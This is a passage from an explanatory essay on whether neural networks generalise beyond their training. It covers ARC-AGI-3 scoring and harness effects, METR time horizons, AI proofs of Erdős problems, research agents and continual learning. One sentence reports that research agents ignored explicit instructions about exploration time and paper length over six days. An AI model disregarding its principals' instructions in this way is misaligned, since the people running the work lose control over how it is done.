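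To check roughly whether two games were different, the designers compared the length of a program that solves both with the combined length of two separate solutions. If the joint program was at least 50% shorter, the games were probably too similar. This is a sensible way to count methods instead of tasks, which the experiments with generated worlds could not do, but the threshold is lenient. Two 400-line programs with 350 lines in common could be merged into one of 450 lines, which is 44% shorter than the two combined, so the games would still pass as different.

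Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 private. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. Half of them are for testing commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and the foundation keeps the other half for its competition.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first attempt. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people collectively but doesn't mean that a typical person finishes every game.

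### Counting moves

An AI model's score depends on how many actions it takes, since each action is a piece of experience with the game. Thinking is free. For each level, ARC Prize takes the people who completed it and uses the number of actions needed by the one in the middle as the human baseline. The model's score for the level is

level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. ARC Prize ends the attempt at five times the baseline because the runs are expensive. A model can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline on a level, but this can't make up for levels it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6, so a model that matches the baseline on the first two levels and finishes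 no others scores (1 + 2)/21, or 14%.

So a score of 50% doesn't mean that the model solved half the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester would have scored only 48% on the public games.

Scores at launch were very low. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the private games with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%, according to the April revision of the paper. In March, when the baseline was still the second-best of the ten people, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, by Gemini.

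A much simpler system had scored higher, 12.58%, in a preview competition the year before, although on only three hidden games. It used a small network to predict which actions would change the picture. The foundation describes both leading entries as trying as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination. The language models scored low because they failed to learn from what they saw, not because the games were beyond any program.

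### What went wrong in 160 replays

ARC Prize could observe this because it recorded every action with the model's reasoning. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote out the correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

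In the most common failure, a model identified an action's effect but not its purpose. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key dip the container in paint. It never combined these actions into a plan to copy the target, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook the new games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and many other familiar games, then wasted actions testing the rules of those games. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout. This is mapping from a known domain, because the new game looked like a familiar one and the model produced the behaviour that suited the familiar one.

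The third type of failure appeared after a success. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, an error that did not matter on that level. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept the assumption that had seemed to work, went on clicking on the targets, and never recovered. In another game, it worked out that movements were mirrored and, after 227 steps, that the mirror line could be moved, but then it started following rules it had made up.

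Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and kept it when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but did not commit to it. ARC Prize gives no count for each type of failure, and it had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to get its reasoning, so the study describes how models fail better than it measures how often. But it supports reading 2, that networks work only near their training distribution, more directly than a low score could, because in some cases the model's written reasoning shows which familiar game it was drawing on.

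### The jump in scores, and the harness

The scores then rose quickly. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. In July, the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend held. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that the model translated games into algebra and wrote down equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before.

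Five days after ARC Prize published that score, OpenAI reported that ARC Prize's official harness was limiting its models' performance. The harness discarded the private reasoning a model produces before each reply and kept only the moves and the short visible replies, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A single picture has 4,096 cells, so this limit leaves room for about forty pictures, and some levels take even a good player fifty moves.

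OpenAI ran the same model in a harness that kept its private reasoning and replaced the record with a summary when it got too long (compaction). On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the private games, which are harder, so the comparison of the two scores in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* isn't valid.

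The harness may also have caused some of the wandering that ARC Prize noticed in the replays, where GPT-5.5 kept returning to Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of settling on one theory. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to form a theory again each time.

Some improvements from harnesses are of a different kind. A team at Duke University built a harness for three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, but in yet another game the model stayed at 0% with it. The foundation concluded that such harnesses succeed largely because of what their designers know about the games. In July, Chollet accordingly ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use, if the settings and the cost are reported.

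### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes a model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and compacts long records, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on private games at each setting for the amount of reasoning.

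| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol got that score in the Standard harness. Astra's score in that harness was 62.7%, so the fair comparison still shows a very large increase in about two months.

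The first row of the table shows an odd result. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with low effort. A likely explanation is that without private reasoning, Astra reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas with low effort it reasons in private and then loses the result. If so, what Astra retains of its own reasoning matters more than how long it reasons before each move.

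Reports differ over whether the higher score should count. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use, while The Next Web notes that it relies on documented features open to any customer. That makes the adapter acceptable by Chollet's standard from July. Testing with it is also arguably closer to the conditions for people, who remember what they were thinking one move ago. But Astra could also write notes, which human testers had nowhere to do.

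The gap between the two columns is more informative about the claim about mappings than either score. Both harnesses use the same network and neither trains it on the games, but one gives it a fuller record of its own experience and reasoning, and with that record it plays almost perfectly. Whether "the network" can learn a new game therefore depends on whether its memory counts as part of the network. A fixed function can learn only from the information in its input, and the Standard harness removes much of that information.

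### Notes, plans and fewer moves

Astra carried forward compact, precise notes, which ARC Prize compares to algebra that the model made up as it went along. In one game with adjustable bars, Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another, it noted the turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing and that it was facing west. It also wrote down how objects affected one another and what it still had to do.

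Earlier experiments showed that a model's account of its own method can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when it added numbers, but it had not done so. Astra's notes are better evidence because they were written during play and passed back to the model as part of its input, so it could use them to choose its next moves. Researchers edited the plans inside the Sokoban agent to see whether its moves changed. ARC Prize did not run this test on Astra's notes, though it would be easy.

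In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Together, these programs amount to a world model that anyone can read. ARC Prize treats these runs as a joint performance of Astra and its tools.

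Astra also needed fewer actions than people. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that models might eventually solve the games but would need much more exploration than people. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has understood a game plays it about as efficiently as a person.

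Astra cost far more to run than people did. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while people cost the foundation roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra learned each game from fewer moves than people did, but the ARC-AGI-3 score includes only the experience a model gains in the game itself. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes account of all the experience behind a skill, including training. People bring a lifetime of experience too, so there's no simple way to correct the score for prior experience.

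### Had the models practised on similar games?

The foundation had worried about this from the start, and it warned in its paper that a developer could train a model on large numbers of artificial games resembling ARC-AGI-3. Its official leaderboard is meant for models that have had no special preparation, but the foundation cannot inspect what companies train on. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 was the first leading model developed after the format became public. Astra came later.

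The best evidence so far comes from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games that Guanghan Ning built. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

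Opus 5 knew the rules before it made a move, so it must have recognized the game rather than discovered the rules by playing. GPT-5.5 had also matched a new game to one it knew, but it wrongly took the game for Breakout. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that a poor result on one strange game may be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

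Opus 5 therefore seems likely to have had some practice on similar games, but this probably doesn't explain the entire gain. It is unclear whether the same is true of Astra. Testing it on Witness, or on any set of games whose format has never been public, would help more than another run on ARC-AGI-3. The open competition weakly suggests that practice on known games has limits. ARC Prize (2026) announced the winners of its first milestone, which ran to the end of June, and one of them said that results on the public games had poorly predicted the score on the hidden ones. The first-placed team, Tufa Labs, found that its model played worse with handmade tools than when it could improvise in code.

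Astra may have practised on many similar games, but it still had to find out the rules of private games designed by people outside OpenAI. Its result is stronger evidence than AdA's against reading 3, that networks cannot acquire a new strategy after training, because AdA's test tasks came largely from the generator used to train it. The designers of Astra's test games deliberately used ideas that every player already has, so the objection that Astra merely recombined familiar mechanics, such as pushing, mirroring and matching, applies to people too. Chollet says that an intelligent agent recombines known abstractions in new situations.

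His narrower claim still holds, because he had already exempted systems that reason at length before answering, and Astra writes out a great deal of reasoning, privately or in its notes. In January 2026 the foundation described highly efficient adaptation that leads to major innovations as science fiction. Less than eight months later, a model was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. The foundation's outlook now looks too cautious, at least for games, though these games do not test whether adaptation leads to major innovations.

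OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as generally capable as a human. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalization, but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and Knoop says the evidence for that is lacking. Chollet, who reviewed the foundation's post, proposed a different criterion in 2024. He would accept that AGI had arrived when people could no longer make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is working on its next test.

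The foundation's main reservation is that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. This makes them much easier to learn from than most environments. A robot has to push a sticking door many times to learn how often it opens, because each push provides little information. In a deterministic game, pressing a key once is usually enough to learn what it does in that situation, and the player can restart the level if the result is bad.

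## Evidence from agents doing real work

In his 2017 post on the Keras blog, Chollet predicted that no amount of data would be enough to train a deep learning model to write software from a product description. He thought the same of any other task that required reasoning, such as long-term planning or applying the scientific method.

AI companies now say that their models do much of this work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code, up from low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Both claims come from companies that sell the models. Anthropic's figure also measures only code, and people may still have decided what to build and checked the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor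 and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the training.

Their own experiment provides independent evidence. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a research question in words, and the agents wrote the software for hundreds of experiments, ran it and repaired it when it failed. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

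Chollet's prediction, as he stated it, was wrong. He wrote that more layers and more training data would bring only superficial improvement, but the networks inside these agents are still trained by gradient descent on very large amounts of data. This counts against the defence that he meant only a network that produces the code in one go, not agents that run their code, read the error messages and try again.

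Chollet underestimated how much training data could cover, but his claim about novelty could still be right. Most software that people ask for resembles existing software, and programmers have published huge amounts of code, so a model may turn a description into a codebase without going far from its training distribution.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

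1. Pay professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take.
2. Run an agent six times on each of more than a hundred such tasks.
3. Fit a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. Find the length at which this chance is 50%. This is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve has roughly the form

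chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is not the time the agent spends working. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has one of the last usable values. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, lists its 50% horizon as about 12 hours and its 80% horizon as about 70 minutes. These values imply a k of about 0.6, which is a very flat curve. On that curve, Opus 4.6 would still have a one-in-three chance at a task that takes a person 36 hours. Because the curve is so flat, a few more successes or failures on the longest tasks would shift the 50% horizon a lot, and METR's 95% confidence interval for this model runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

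In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had logged no further update by 6 October. The best agents now succeed at so many of the tasks that few failures remain to show where their limit is. This makes the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis, as METR (2026) explained in March. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The upward trend is much larger than these corrections, with horizons doubling about every 131 days since 2023.

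METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. An agent needs a strategy for long tasks, but success does not show whether the strategy was new, because an agent could finish a twelve-hour task by repeating a familiar debugging routine.

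A task's length is also only part of what makes it hard for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Familiarity might explain some of this, but METR's figures cannot separate it from other causes. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they were scored on the whole result instead of by an automatic test.

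Another measurement comes closer to the critics' idea of a mapping, because the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon under this condition at probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a different set of tasks from METR's. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate for Astra is rough because it solved nearly all their tasks, but a network that has to answer at once can apparently do things that take a person 15 minutes or more.

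### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot look up an answer that nobody has found, but it can be hard to tell whether anyone has. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

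In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set up a controlled test for the research organization Epoch AI. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He chose only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had no human help or internet access, but it could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

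A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost $405. Their further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, brought Astra's total to five. The table covers all attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
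|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers with distinct totals | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: colouring infinite networks | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside dense networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

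Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Powers of two give a fraction of 1/2, and the best construction before Astra's gave about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for any positive fraction, a large enough set can have a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

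Nobody had proved or disproved any of the 68 before August 2026, so Astra could not have memorized the answers, but its proofs may still use familiar ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small variation that everyone had missed. Problem 548, for example, had been open since 1962, but its proof is short and uses the standard technique of counting one collection of arrangements in two ways and comparing the results. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects mathematicians to need time to understand how it relates to earlier work.

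Astra's repeated solutions suggest that it was not simply recalling one argument for each problem. On a first inspection, its four proofs for problem 126 contained three distinct arguments, and so did its six disproofs for problem 74. The proofs may draw on known methods, but specialists knew those methods too and had not solved the problems with them. This is evidence against a strict version of reading 2, on which a network can answer only questions very close to ones in its training data. It is compatible with Chollet's weaker claim that models reason well only in domains they know, since they know mathematics very well.

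A success rate of 3% is also far lower than public announcements might suggest. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." Five conjectures were solved, and 56 of the rest remained unsolved after two to five complete attempts each. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October the number solved by anyone had risen to 17, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The controlled run therefore had not reached the limit of what AI could do, but a success rate cannot be calculated from finished proofs alone.

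The need to write in Lean probably lowers scores, because a model may find an argument and still fail to formalize it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Even with a Lean proof, SiliconANGLE notes, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters.

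### Research without a proof checker

Epoch's test took its questions from Erdős and used Lean to check the answers. Researchers often have neither advantage, and Kirgis and colleagues tested agents under those conditions. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data in tables differ from the data a model relies on. An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on its language model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's paper on a scale from 1 to 6.

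The reviewers gave the two papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with ideas similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a network without success and concluded that no such signal was useful, which the reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

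The agents had access to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds of review, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither changed its basic approach after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent.

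The agents changed their behaviour when a program crashed, but not when reviewers told them the plan was bad. Opus 4.7 had shown a similar weakness in the ARC games, where it kept a theory that had stopped working. This gives some support to reading 3, that a frozen network cannot acquire a new strategy, as a description of what these agents usually do, but it doesn't prove that they are unable to. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or stuck to an early conclusion.

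Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. No person attempted the same questions in six days for comparison. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, reproduced nearly all the failures, so the harness is unlikely to be the main cause. The experiment took place before GPT-6 Astra was released, and that model did far better than either model in the ARC games.

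Both results fit Chollet and colleagues' view from January 2026 that automation works when a model has knowledge of the domain and something can check its answers. In the Erdős test, a wrong proof failed to compile, and Astra could try again. In the research test, the agents learned from the reviews that their papers were inadequate, but they had to work out for themselves what would be better.

### Learning on the job

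A person who has spent a week on a rejected paper brings some experience to the next one, but an agent with frozen weights starts the next one with the same network. Most language-model agents work this way, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), because updating the weights continually is costly and complicated.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that powerful agents will have to learn mainly from their own experience. They say that models are using up the best human-written material, which cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made, so further progress needs data that agents generate themselves and that improve as the agents do. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working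 with a program that checks proofs.

They also want feedback to come from the results of the agent's actions. An expert who only reads a cake recipe will not reward one that is better than it looks, but someone who eats the cake can. They think longer reasoning cannot replace this feedback. An agent trained on human reasoning from a thousand years ago might have explained physics in religious terms and would have needed experiments to discover the mistake. They envisage agents that have one stream of experience lasting months or years and plan with a world model, which they correct whenever its predictions fail.

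A footnote in the paper allows such an agent to adapt "by any means", including changes to the weights and learning from feedback in the input. By that definition, an agent with frozen weights can learn from experience.

Sutton has since become more critical of language models, and in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he called them a dead end. In the notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel summarizes the argument that these models cannot learn on the job however large they get, so continual learning will require a new architecture. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objected that "the weights never change" while a model is in use. His main reason is what he and Javed, his former student, call the big world hypothesis: the world is far more complex than any agent, so whatever the agent knows is a rough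 approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

The usual reply is that an agent can make these adjustments in its notes. In *Memento-Skills*, a frozen language model draws on a growing memory of skills. Roughly, the chance that the agent takes action a in situation s is

Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c),

where M is the memory, μ is the chance of retrieving item c from it, and p is the frozen model's chance of choosing a after reading c. If a customer service agent writes down that large refunds need a manager's approval, M changes, and so does the agent's behaviour, although p stays the same. This is the coin game again, with a notebook in place of the list of tosses.

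*Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that this can work. Its agent stored verdicts on its past attempts and the corrections it later received. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. Memory alone produced this substantial gain, but corrections can contain answers, so some of the gain may come from remembering advice instead of discovering a strategy.

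How an agent keeps its memory may also matter. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) compares three methods, using models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The agent can keep its whole history in the input, rewrite a notepad after every turn, or use a separate program that extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant. The test repeats the tasks in different orders, since an agent might do well just because it got helpful tasks first.

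Notes suit knowledge that can be put into words. As an example of what notes might miss, Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but they can relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. Agents also do not always follow written information. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could keep a research log and had explicit instructions about exploration time and paper length, but over six days they ignored both.

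In the ARC games, Astra invented its own notation and, when it had the tools, wrote programs to predict what would happen. This makes it hard to fully accept Javed's claim that current systems completely lack the ability to form new abstractions and plan with them. Sutton's broader claim, that nobody in the field has built a system that learns a model and then plans with it, is too strong, because his paper with Silver cites a DeepMind system that did so in Atari games, Go, chess and shogi. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered for itself.

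In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel disagreed with Sutton, arguing that learning by imitation first can help models learn from real results afterwards. AlphaProof supports his argument, since it began with human proofs. Sutton accepts that prior knowledge is useful, so they mainly disagree about whether today's networks can continue learning from where their training stopped.

Javed acknowledges that the company Cursor already updates the weights of its code-completion model with data from large numbers of users. Updating a model with one person's data is harder, because adjusting the whole network to a single new example can damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says the right algorithm would solve this problem. He proposes giving every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives,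 and regularly adding new units with random weights, so that the network keeps its ability to learn. He and Javed hope to combine these methods within the next couple of years. Javed expects that they would have to train a new model from scratch, because the network must learn which weights to protect at the same time as it learns everything else.
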